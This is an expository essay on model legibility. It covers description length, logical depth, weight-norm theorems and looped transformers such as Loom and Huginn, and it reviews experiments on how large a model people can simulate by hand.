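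Charles Bennett's logical depth, introduced in 1988, measures how long it takes to produce a string from a short description. In simplified form, a string's depth is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, among programs at most s bits longer than the shortest. A string is deep only if all of these programs take a long time. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program contains them and prints them.

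A short program can run each of the 16.7 trillion five-state machines for up to 47,176,870 steps and record whether each one halts. This could take about 8 × 10^20 steps in total. A longer program could save time by recognising common kinds of endless loop. The longest option is to store the whole list of results, which requires 16.7 trillion bits and almost no computation.

Logical depth determines whether a designer's limits on description length and running time are compatible. If a function is deep, every description close to the shortest runs slowly, so the designer has to allow more bits or more steps. A shallow function has a short, fast description, but training may not produce it, and no general method can find it, because computing depth requires knowing K, the length of the shortest description, which is uncomputable.

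Some questions about short programs are hard to answer even when the programs must run within a strict time limit. A short program can quickly test whether any six-digit even number is the sum of two primes. But no one knows whether it would ever answer "no" for an even number above 2, because that question is Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample and whose table takes only about 333 bits. As with the explanation queries, limits that make a single output easy to compute may not help answer questions about every input.

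### A long table that is easy to use

A description can also be long but easy to read. Suppose a telephone directory lists 100,000 people in alphabetical order, each with a random seven-digit number. The numbers alone take about 2.3 million bits, and because they are random, almost certainly no program can store them in much less. Yet a reader can find anyone's number with at most 17 comparisons, by repeatedly checking the middle name among the remaining entries.

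A computer can answer the explanation queries just as easily from a Boolean function's truth table, by searching the entries. With 16 inputs, even finding a minimum sufficient reason takes only about 43 million lookups.

A description's layout affects its readability as much as its length does. The NAND circuit of 196,623 gates described earlier contains a 16-input table of this kind, but a reader who sees only the wiring has to work out that part of it is a table before using it as one.

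A limit of 10,000 bits would therefore exclude the directory and allow Antihydra, although the directory is more useful for looking things up.

### Small weights in a looped network

Description length is also relevant to training. Networks are commonly trained with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero and so favours networks with a small weight norm. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) examines how this preference relates to description length in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly.

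In Musat's networks, every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. The norm here is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to a power p, which is 2 in ordinary weight decay. Dividing the norm by δ^p gives a number N. Each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to N, so N is at least the number of nonzero weights, with equality if every nonzero weight is δ or −δ.

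The theorem covers functions that some program can compute for every input. The smallest possible N for such a function is asymptotic to K/log₂ K, meaning that their ratio approaches 1 as K grows. The proof translates networks into programs and vice versa.

To turn a network into a program, Musat removes the neurons whose weights are all zero, which leaves each weight matrix with at most about N rows and N columns. The program lists the remaining weights row by row. Recording the number of weights in each row takes a number of bits proportional to N, and so does recording their values. Recording each weight's column takes log₂ N bits per weight. The list and a fixed program that can run any looped transformer from such a list together take at most N log₂ N bits plus a constant times N.

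The reverse translation stores a program in the positions of the nonzero weights. For example, five marks on a grid of 100 squares can form about 75 million patterns, so one pattern can store 26 bits, or about five bits per mark. Each mark can store more on a larger grid. Musat numbers all the patterns that a given number of nonzero weights can form in a square matrix, and picks the pattern whose number encodes the program. A small circuit then reads one matrix entry per loop and recovers the program, and a fixed set of weights simulates a universal Turing machine that runs it.

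If a function's shortest program has a million bits (125 kilobytes), K/log₂ K is about 50,000. The theorem's formula suggests a network with about 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size. Each weight would convey about 20 bits, almost entirely through its position.

At this size, however, the formula is far from the number of weights in the proof's construction. Musat's construction uses a matrix with 2,518 rows and columns and about 375,000 nonzero weights, plus the weights of the reading circuit. By the same formulas, the number of nonzero weights in the matrix comes within 10% of K/log₂ K only for programs longer than about 10^113 bits. A better construction could come close for shorter programs, but the theorem doesn't establish how close the two quantities are for any network that someone could build.

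The theorem also concerns the smallest norm among networks that compute the function, and training may not find a network with that norm. Musat notes that the results do not cover training dynamics. The work is a preprint, and Musat reports using language models extensively to construct the proofs and checking what they proposed.

The translation from networks to programs is the more useful half for a legibility bound, because it applies to every network of this type. A small norm guarantees that the function has a short program, even if the network isn't the smallest possible. But a small norm doesn't limit the number of loops. A looped transformer can simulate a Turing machine at one step per loop, so a small one could run the five-state busy beaver champion. It would need about 47 million loops to finish, and its unrolled depth would be at least that large.

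The reverse construction also shows how compression can make a network hard to read. It saves weights by packing the program into the number of a pattern, so changing one bit of the program can change many weights. A reader who looked at individual weights would find almost nothing to interpret.

### Small weights without a loop

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates the weights of residual networks without loops to the size of Boolean circuits. Jacot explains the idea with a simplified measure that, unlike the ordinary weight norm, multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output responds to changes in that weight, then adds up the results. For example, if the output is a weighted sum, a weight of 3 on an input that is typically about 0.01 contributes 0.03, while the same weight on an input of about 1 contributes 3. The theorem needs a more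 complicated version of the measure, R.

If R is small, most of the network's connections can be removed. Jacot proves that on the order of R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within ε of the original. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 connections, whether the network started with a million or a billion. The pruned network translates into a Boolean circuit of similar size. Jacot also goes from circuits to networks, combining a series of increasingly accurate circuits into one residual network and bounding its R.

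These two bounds don't match. Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so a function with a 1,000-gate circuit might end up with a million. R also depends on how smoothly the function varies. Musat describes Jacot's result as an equivalence between circuit size and weight norm, which is a fair summary of the idea but stronger than the theorem.

Small weights measure different things in the two theorems mainly because of the loop. Suppose a network has to start with any 64-bit number, apply Antihydra's rule for h 1,000 times, and output the result. A looped network can store the rule once, along with the number of repetitions, but a network without loops needs parts for every repetition unless there is a shortcut. With school addition, the loop-free network needs about 1.8 million gates. Doubling the number of repetitions adds one bit to the looped network's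 description but more than triples the number of gates in the loop-free circuit.

A preference for small weights therefore favours short programs when the network has a loop, and small computations when it doesn't. The theorems also differ in how they measure weights and in whether the network must compute the function exactly, so they don't isolate the effect of the loop. But the direction of the effect is clear, because a loop-free network needs weights for each step. Jacot similarly argues that, when fitting data, small circuits do roughly as well as short programs unless the program's running time greatly exceeds its length.

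A reader can carry out a circuit with s gates by hand in at most s steps, but a program of s bits can take far more than s steps to run.

### What a length limit is good for

The best argument for limiting description length is that it restricts how much arbitrary detail a network can contain. The selector construction fits any table of 1,024 coin tosses into fewer than 1,000 gates, but a 500-bit limit on the description excludes nearly all such tables. A large computation can meet that limit only if its parts repeat or follow some rule. The written-out circuit for the PRESENT cipher repeats one small table hundreds of times, while a short description gives the table once and specifies where to use it. Someone reading that description has much less to learn than someone reading the wiring list.

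A length limit also supports a guarantee about accuracy. Musat uses a standard theorem to show that a network with a short description will probably do well on new examples if it fits enough training examples perfectly. If a network with a million-bit description perfectly fits ten million independent examples, its error rate on new examples from the same source is very likely below 10%. The guarantee holds however long the network takes to run, and whether or not anyone understands it.

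Adding a time limit to the size limit keeps the reader's work within a practical bound. A limit of 10,000 bits allows about 200 words of ordinary text, and a limit of 720 steps allows an hour of work at five seconds per step. These limits exclude the five-state champion, which runs for about 65,000 times the allowed number of steps. They also exclude the telephone directory, which takes less than two minutes to use but is over 200 times the allowed size.

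## Looped transformers: few weights, many steps

A looped transformer reuses its layers, so it can run a very long computation with few weights. Some researchers have set the weights by hand to prove what looped transformers can do. Others have trained looped language models and studied what happens from one loop to the next.

### A transformer that runs a program

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) designed a looped transformer that works as a general-purpose computer. Its input is a grid of numbers. The first columns are a scratchpad, the next ones are memory, and the rest contain a program, one instruction per column. Each pass through the layers carries out one instruction and outputs an updated grid, which becomes the input to the next pass.

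The simplest version has only one kind of instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c), short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It subtracts the number in column a from the number in column b and stores the result in column b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to the instruction in column c; otherwise it continues with the next instruction. With unlimited memory, this one instruction is enough to write any computer program. The transformer that runs these programs has nine layers.

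Suppose the grid has 16 columns, numbered 0 to 15, and stores whole numbers in eight bits. Column 0 is the scratchpad, columns 1 to 7 are memory, and columns 8 to 15 are for the program:

```
column 1:   0        column 8:   SUBLEQ(3, 4, 15)
column 2:  -1        column 9:   SUBLEQ(1, 1, 8)
column 3:   3        column 15:  SUBLEQ(1, 2, 15)
column 4:   5
```

The scratchpad also holds the program counter, which is the column number of the next instruction. It starts at 8. The first pass then goes as follows:

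1. Attention fetches the instruction. Every column carries its own number in binary, with −1 in place of 0, so the code for column 8 is +1, −1, −1, −1. Multiplying the counter's code by a column's code, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives 4 for column 8 and at most 2 for any other program or memory column. Softmax, at a very sharp setting, turns this difference into an almost exact choice of column 8. (The scratchpad also matches itself, so attention returns the average of the old scratchpad contents and the instruction. The layer then doubles the average and subtracts the old contents.)
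2. Two attention operations use the same matching method to copy the 3 from column 3 and the 5 from column 4.
3. The next layers subtract. They flip the bits of 3, which turns 00000011 into 11111100, and add 1 to get 11111101, the code for −3. Adding 5, or 00000101, and dropping the final carry gives 00000010, which is 2.
4. Attention writes the 2 into column 4.
5. Since 2 is greater than zero, the program doesn't jump, and the counter moves to 9.
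6. The last layer rounds off the small errors that softmax leaves behind.

In the second pass, the instruction in column 9 subtracts column 1 from itself. The result is always 0, so the program jumps back to column 8. In the third pass, 2 − 3 is −1, so the program jumps to column 15. The instruction there subtracts 0 from −1 and jumps to itself, so further passes change nothing. Giannou and colleagues end a program this way.

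Three passes through nine layers give an unrolled depth of 27. With the same weights and program, if column 4 had started at 100 instead of 5, the run would have taken 34 subtractions and 33 jumps back, or 67 passes, for an unrolled depth of 603.

A more flexible version replaces subtraction with a choice of functions, such as matrix multiplication. With 13 layers, it can approximately invert a matrix or run the standard training method for neural networks on data in its input. Giannou and colleagues caution that their designs have nothing in common with how real language models are trained.

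### Twenty-two instructions in eight layers

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the design to 22 kinds of instruction and reduces it to eight layers. It turns every operation into a subtraction. Loom adds a number by subtracting its negative and copies a number by subtracting 0 from it, so one arithmetic layer is enough for all 22 instructions. Turkcan also wrote a compiler that translates programs from a subset of the C programming language.

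One of these programs, the game Snake, has 210 instructions and takes about 84 passes per update. A simple 3D shooting game has 531 instructions and takes about 500 passes per update, an unrolled depth of 4,000. Loom passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests, and its results matched those of an ordinary program that carries out the same instructions without a transformer.

Loom's default version has 4.7 million weights, but Turkcan reports that 99.9% of them are zero and that the others take only 27 values. Software that skips the zeros needs about 8,000 weights. Loom is therefore about as sparse as the sparsest language models of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues. Its weights are also easier to interpret, because Turkcan chose each nonzero one for a known purpose.

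But the same weights run both Snake and the shooting game. A reader who has studied every weight knows how the machine carries out each instruction, but not which game it will play. That depends on the program, which is in the input and so doesn't count toward a limit on parameters. Each instruction consists of three ten-bit column numbers, so the shooting game takes 15,930 bits. The default version has room for 928 instructions, or 27,840 bits. A longer program needs no extra weights in Loom until the columns run out, whereas Musat's looped networks need more weights for a longer program because they store it in the positions of their nonzero weights.

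A program can be easier to read in the input than spread over thousands of weights, because every instruction has the same format and a known place. But the program may still be hard to understand. With enough columns, the nine-layer SUBLEQ machine could run Antihydra, and fully understanding the machine's layers wouldn't settle whether Antihydra ever halts.

### What extra loops add in theory

A hand-built machine loops for as long as its program requires, but theorists have also studied what a looped transformer can compute if the number of loops grows slowly with input length. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) answer this question for padded transformers, which receive extra blank symbols after the input. The blanks give the transformer more positions for parallel computation, much as extra gates make a circuit wider.

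A padded transformer with a fixed number of layers and no loop can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if its numbers have a fixed number of bits, and exactly those in TC0 if the number of bits grows at least with the logarithm of the input length N. Svete and colleagues prove that looping extends both results. If the transformer repeats its layers about (log N)^d times, it matches AC^d and TC^d respectively, the classes of problems solved by circuits with the same kinds of gates, polynomial size and a depth that grows as (log N)^d. The results assume that one efficient algorithm can construct the transformer for every input length. Widening the network or adding still more precision doesn't extend what it can compute.

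Even logarithmic looping, where d is 1, probably adds a great deal to what a transformer can compute. Suppose a model has to work out the final order of five cups from a list of a million shuffles. Following the list from left to right takes a million steps. But any two consecutive shuffles are equivalent to a single one, so the model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, do the same with the results, and finish in 20 rounds. Each doubling of the list adds only one round. A 2025 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, which Svete and colleagues cite, uses this kind of method to show that looped transformers can recognise all regular languages, which are those that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading each string once.

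No transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem for lists of every length unless TC0 equals NC1. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log N. Most theorists think the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

Like the results on AC0 and TC0, these theorems describe families and don't limit what a particular model with 32 loops might contain. But they show that the depth of the equivalent circuit depends on the number of loops, which a count of stored layers doesn't include.

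Loops can also replace steps in a chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps that many language models write before answering. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, prove that a model that loops L times per token can simulate L steps of a machine for each token it writes. (A token is usually a word or part of a word, but here it records the machine's state.) With 100 loops, a simulation that would otherwise take a million tokens takes 10,000, and the text shows only every hundredth step. The proof assumes that the machine's input is already in the model's internal memory. Zhou and Lu ran no experiments, and they suspect that models would find such hidden steps hard to learn.

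### Eight stored layers and 132 unrolled ones

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. Two opening layers turn the text into an internal form, four layers loop, and two closing layers use the result to predict the next token. The looped layers start from a random state. In each loop, they receive the state from the previous loop and the output of the opening layers. The number of loops varied at random during training, averaging about 32.

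At 32 loops, Huginn's unrolled depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. A limit of ten stored layers would allow Huginn but exclude an ordinary transformer with twelve.

Looping also adds arithmetic. About 1.5 billion of Huginn's 3.5 billion parameters are in the looped layers, and using them 32 times takes about as much arithmetic as running an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, according to Geiping and colleagues. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare Huginn with a 112-billion-parameter model instead. They multiply all 3.5 billion parameters by 32, which overstates the arithmetic because more than half of the parameters are outside the loop. Their own model, Loopie, applies each of its 27 stored layers twice in a row, for an unrolled depth of 54.

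### Do the loops settle?

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied the looped models Huginn, Ouro and Parcae, along with a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to use a loop. They ran the models on 256 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions. For each layer, they measured how far its output in each loop was from its output in the 128th. This distance quickly fell to almost nothing in Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, while Ouro's state kept drifting.

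Once the state entering the looped layers stops changing, each layer repeats the same computation in every loop, and the state goes through the same cycle of layer outputs. Blayney and colleagues also compared the attention patterns of all the layers over eight loops and found that each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops. This was true even of Ouro, although its patterns changed in later loops.

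A model's design partly determines whether it settles. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models and found that none were stable unless every loop received the original input again, as in Huginn. Most designs were stable with this addition, but Ouro's arrangement of layers was not.

A reader can check that a state is settled by running it through the loop just once more. The check doesn't explain how the model reached that state or why it settled there and not on another.

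### Do the loops carry out an algorithm?

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for reasoning steps inside Huginn by translating its intermediate states into words while it did arithmetic without writing out its working. It found little evidence of a structured sequence of steps, but the states could encode steps in a form that this translation misses. Huginn also scored much higher on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps than when it relied on its loops alone.

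An algorithm is easier to recognise when the correct intermediate results are known. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, 2026) trained small looped transformers on problems like the one with the cups. In one task, the model received a list of rearrangements of four objects and had to give the combined rearrangement after each item. In models that learned the task, the run of correct answers started at the beginning of the list and grew by a nearly constant number of items per loop.

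The number of items a model solved per loop depended on how many loops it had in training. Models with one loop per item solved one item per loop, and models with a quarter as many loops solved about four. When Zhang and colleagues altered the state at one position during one loop, the errors spread along the list at the same rate. This is good evidence that the loops carry out the steps of an algorithm. The algorithm is a slow one that works through the list in order. On these tasks, ordinary transformers without shared layers learned a faster one that combines items in pairs.

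Zhang and colleagues also explain why an algorithm like this is easy to miss. Once the state has settled, leaving out a loop changes nothing, and successive loops look alike whatever happened before. They trained 64 models on two simple tasks. Some worked on longer inputs and others failed completely, but leaving out a single loop never changed a correct answer in any of the 50 models that solved enough problems to test. Likewise, after the SUBLEQ program above reaches column 15, every pass leaves the grid unchanged, so you can't tell from those passes that the program had been subtracting threes.

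The repeating patterns that Blayney and colleagues found are therefore consistent with an algorithm in the early loops. Researchers looking for one would have to study the loops that run before the state settles.

### How much do later loops contribute?

Huginn can skip many of its later loops with little effect on accuracy. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) let the model stop looping once its state had almost stopped changing. This nearly doubled its speed, and it scored 33.66% on GSM8K, compared with 33.21% for the full 32 loops.

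For 10–15% of tokens, though, the model gave one prediction a high probability early on and then moved away from it in later loops. Many of these tokens were numbers or arithmetic operators. When Yu and colleagues replaced such tokens at random, 52.9% of previously correct solutions became wrong, compared with 31.3% when they replaced other tokens. The later loops can therefore change predictions that matter to the answer, even though they do little for most tokens.

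Extra loops can also worsen performance. In one group of models that Zhang and colleagues trained, average accuracy on lists of 32 rearrangements rose from 38% after four loops to 97% after 16, then fell to 78% after 48. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained separate 7-billion-parameter coding models with one to four loops. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems, the one-loop model scored 43.0%, the two-loop model 64.4%, and the three-loop model 27.6%.

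Yang and colleagues used an unusual design, so this doesn't show that two loops are best in general. To run the loops in parallel, their models give each token the previous loop's state for the token before it. They argue that this mismatch does about the same harm in every loop, while each extra loop helps less than the one before. Still, several recent models use few loops. Loopie has two and Ouro has four, so their unrolled depths are only two and four times their stored depths, compared with 16.5 times for Huginn.

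### One block or a changing state

These findings support two views of how readable looped models are. The optimistic view is that a reader has less to learn because every loop uses the same layers. Someone who understood Huginn's four looped layers would know the rules for 128 of its 132 unrolled layers. In the small models of Zhang and colleagues, the single rule "each loop extends the correct part of the list by one item" describes every loop until the list is finished.

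The important information may instead be in the changing state. In Loom, for example, the first layer always fetches an instruction, the fourth always subtracts and the fifth always writes the result. Attention also stays similar in form from pass to pass, because the first layer always focuses on the column that the program counter gives. One measure used by Blayney and colleagues records how widely attention spreads but not which positions it focuses on, so on Loom it would probably give much the same results for Snake as for the shooting game.

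A repeated attention pattern is evidence that a layer keeps the same role, but it doesn't mean the state is simple. There is also no good evidence that Huginn or Ouro runs anything like a hidden Loom program. Searches so far have found little structure of that kind, and many of Huginn's later loops contribute little.

A reader can learn what a looped layer does to a given state by studying the layer once, but to explain a particular answer, the reader also has to follow the state until it settles. If Huginn always settled within ten loops, the reader would have to follow 44 unrolled layers instead of 132. But a legibility bound could use the smaller number only if someone had shown that the model settles that quickly on every input, which tests on 256 maths problems can't do.

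### What a budget has to count

A depth limit for a looped model has to apply to its unrolled depth. It also has to be a maximum, since a model that can stop early may need more loops for some inputs than for others. If the model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the depth adds up across tokens. At 32 loops per token, Huginn runs 132,000 layers in sequence to generate a 1,000-token answer.

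Working memory needs a separate limit. If a loop has a fixed input and only ten bits of its memory can change between passes, it has at most 1,024 possible states and must return to an earlier one within 1,024 passes. A computer can list all the states and determine whether the loop ever reaches a particular one, however long it runs. Thirty bits give about a billion states, which is still manageable. Loom in its default form has 64 eight-bit memory cells and a ten-bit program counter, for a total of 522 bits. That gives 2^522 possible states, far too many to list.

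Trained language models have much more working memory. Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers per token. Attention also needs stored results from earlier tokens. Yang and colleagues explain that an ordinary looped model stores a separate set of these for every layer in every loop. For Huginn, that is about 1.4 million numbers per token, so a text of 4,096 tokens would need 5.7 billion, more than the model has parameters. Huginn can reduce this by sharing stored results between loops.

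The budget must also cover any program in the input. If the program is permanent, the designer can count it as part of the network, so the shooting game would add 15,930 bits to the description of Loom's weights. If users can supply their own programs, the bound can cover either every program up to a stated length or only the machine that runs them. A bound on the machine alone guarantees nothing about what a particular program does.

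The reader's effort also depends on whether they work from the program or the weights. At five seconds per instruction, a person who knows Loom's instruction set could follow one update of Snake in seven minutes. Working from the weights, the same person would need 11 hours for a single instruction, even if each of the 8,000 nonzero weights required only one five-second multiplication.

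## How large a model people can simulate

At five seconds per step, a person could work through the 60-gate parity circuit in five minutes if they kept a steady pace and made no mistakes. Several experiments in which people worked through real models give a rough idea of how large a model a person can simulate.

### Total size and the work for one prediction

Lipton suggests that simulatability may take two forms, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. He writes that, in the strictest sense, a person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once.

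A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but any one input passes through only 10 of them. A person who takes five seconds per test needs 50 seconds to make a prediction and 85 minutes to read the whole tree. In a linear model with 1,023 weights, every prediction can involve every weight, so making one can take as long as reading the whole model.

Whether a decision tree's depth or its total size matters depends on the question. One path explains why a single loan application was rejected, but it may not show whether the tree ever uses an applicant's age.

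The benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires that a person be able to inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output for a given input, and it limits the depth of its standard decision trees to ensure this. A depth limit directly controls the work needed for one prediction but only loosely controls total size, since each extra level can double the number of leaves. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) instead counts the units a reviewer would have to inspect to characterise the whole model. It describes this count as an approximation that timing real people would improve.

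### Following a worksheet

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all of which gave yes or no answers on artificial data with two to five inputs. (A logistic regression computes a weighted sum and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Here, 0.5 or more meant yes.)

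Participants received the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets that led them through every multiplication and addition, and they could use a search engine as a calculator. They then had to say what each model would output if one input changed slightly. For this second question, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that random guessing would be right half the time on each question.

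| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Random guessing would get both questions right 25% of the time. For the network, the 54% on the changed input is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Simulating a network took some participants more than 30 minutes. Slack and colleagues had planned to include data with ten inputs but dropped it when a pilot study took too long.

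Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. In their count, a tree path with ten tests takes 32 operations, about three per test. Participants took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above 100 operations. No tree or regression in the study was that large, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or something else about networks.

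These scores don't fit a constant error rate per step. If every participant either worked out the answer or guessed at random, about 27% simulated the logistic regression and 20% the network. The regression takes at most 15 arithmetic steps. The network on the example worksheet has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and an output, and takes 47 steps. If independent slips had stopped 73% of people within the regression's 15 steps, fewer than 2% would have completed the network's 47 without one. Some slips may not have changed the final yes or no, but many participants probably failed for another reason. Slack and colleagues suspect that some didn't understand the regression and network tasks at all.

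### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. Participants read rules about an imaginary alien's food preferences or medical treatment. One rule might be that the alien wants fruit or grains if it is laughing and it is the weekend. Depending on the question, participants had to make a recommendation that fitted the rules, check whether a given recommendation did, or decide whether replacing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right.

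Six experiments recruited 150 people each. More than half failed the practice questions, so the analysis covers only 367 of the 900. Three kinds of complexity varied:

- **Length.** Sets had 2, 5 or 10 rules. Each extra rule added about 1 second to the time for a correct answer, so going from 2 rules to 10 added 8 or 9 seconds.
- **New concepts.** The rules used one, three or five intermediate concepts, such as "festive" for "weekend and laughing". Each extra concept added about 6 seconds, or 24 seconds for going from one to five.
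- **Repetition.** The facts about the alien appeared between two and five times in the rules. This had no statistically significant effect on response time.

The text and the results table are inconsistent about whether the effect of length was significant in the food setting or the medical one, but the estimates are similar in both settings. None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed.

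The researchers expected named concepts to help, but participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rule spelled it out. This matters for limits on description length, because defining something once and reusing it is a standard way to shorten a description. But the concepts were new to the participants, and named concepts might be faster when they are familiar or when a model uses them many times.

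A rule count can also miss the effort of combining rules. In some models, each rule that applies adds or subtracts points, and the total gives the prediction. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examined three methods that produce such models and found that rules about the same inputs can apply together with opposite effects. If one rule adds 3 points for an income above $30,000 and another subtracts 2 for an income above $50,000, a reader needs both rules to work out the effect of a $60,000 income. The number of rules that apply to each case is therefore a better guide to the effort of tracing a prediction than the readability of each rule.

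### Two weights or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so participants' results could differ only because of how the model looked.

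In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature model and its weights came closest, while those who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights.

This suggests that showing people a model slightly too large for them can be worse than showing them nothing. People may still be able to add up eight products, since nothing required participants to do the sum and many may have guessed.

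### A budget for a human reader

Only the largest networks in Slack's study were consistently too hard for participants to simulate, and it isn't clear that size was the reason. Any size budget therefore has to combine results from several experiments.

The usual reference for how large a model people can hold in mind is the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate, cited by Lage and colleagues, that working memory holds about seven items. An item can be complex if it is familiar. For example, the nine letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as the names of three American agencies. The apartment experiments didn't test memory, but their results are consistent with a limit of roughly this size, since people coped with two weights but not eight.

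The evidence suggests that people without tools can follow about ten simple steps to work out one prediction from a written model. Most people who passed Lage's practice questions could use ten rules, and about three quarters of Slack's participants followed a tree correctly. With a worksheet and a calculator, perhaps a fifth of people can complete around 50 arithmetic steps. A designer who wants ordinary readers to simulate a model should aim for 10 to 50 steps per prediction, and no experiment supports going above 100. The 60-gate parity circuit is slightly above the target range, and the 48,000-gate logic gate network is about 1,000 times its upper limit.

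These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. One reason is that the budget depends on how reliable the reader has to be. A person who makes a mistake on 1% of steps completes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. If the error rate is 0.1%, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to 90%. Doing the work twice and comparing the results catches many slips but doubles the time.

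The limit also depends on the reader. The participants in these studies were mostly laypeople earning a few dollars for a short task. An expert with a strong reason to check a model might work for hours, at about 720 steps an hour, so 1,000 steps is a plausible upper limit for a determined person, though none of these studies tested it.

Newer work has barely narrowed the range. *ReShap* (2026), for example, asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and recorded their time and accuracy over four trials. But everyone used the same tree, so the experiment can't show how performance changes with tree size.

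### Carrying out steps without understanding them

Slack's worksheets show that a person can simulate a model with little understanding of it. The last step of the logistic regression worksheet is to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when the total is at least 0. Someone who understood the formula could skip it and check the sign of the total, but someone who didn't would get the same answer by following the worksheet.

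The example network shows the same thing on a larger scale. Its inputs are −85 and −17, and its second layer has three neurons, each of which outputs 0 if its total is negative. Their totals are −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, so all three output 0. The output neuron's total is then just its constant, −4.78, and the answer is no.

The follow-up question changes the first input from −85 to −89. The answer stays the same because the first neuron's output doesn't depend on its inputs, and the other two neurons are too far below zero for such a small change to activate them. A reader who sees this needs no new arithmetic. But across all the networks, participants did barely better than chance on such questions, even with their own calculations in front of them.

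People can also predict a model well without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's output on unfamiliar time-series data and then described its rule in words. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly after seeing fully correct explanations, only 12 described the rule correctly, while 9 described it wrongly and 2 reported no pattern. Putting a rule into words is difficult, which may account for part of the gap. But the reverse also happened when the explanations were 85% correct, as 9 of the 17 people who described the rule correctly predicted less than 80% of the outputs correctly.

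People can sometimes predict a model's behavior without seeing how it works. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,250 people saw social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without being shown how it worked, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm followed a single concept that came easily to mind and that they applied the same way the algorithm did. This held even for algorithms that used large language models, while some simple word-counting algorithms were hard to predict. A person can guess how a huge model will sort posts about politics because they and the model use the same concept, but this gives them no way to find the cases where the model departs from it.

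One of the main reasons to want a readable model is to catch its mistakes, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's weights helps people do this. Their model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

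The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but not among participants who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. If so, the problem lies partly in how the model is presented, and warning people or having them make their own estimates first can fix it.

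### Why the target is still useful

The same experiments also contain evidence that a readable model helped people who had time to study it and were looking for faults, even though it didn't help people who were pricing one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they saw from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms. They say this would have been much harder with a black box.

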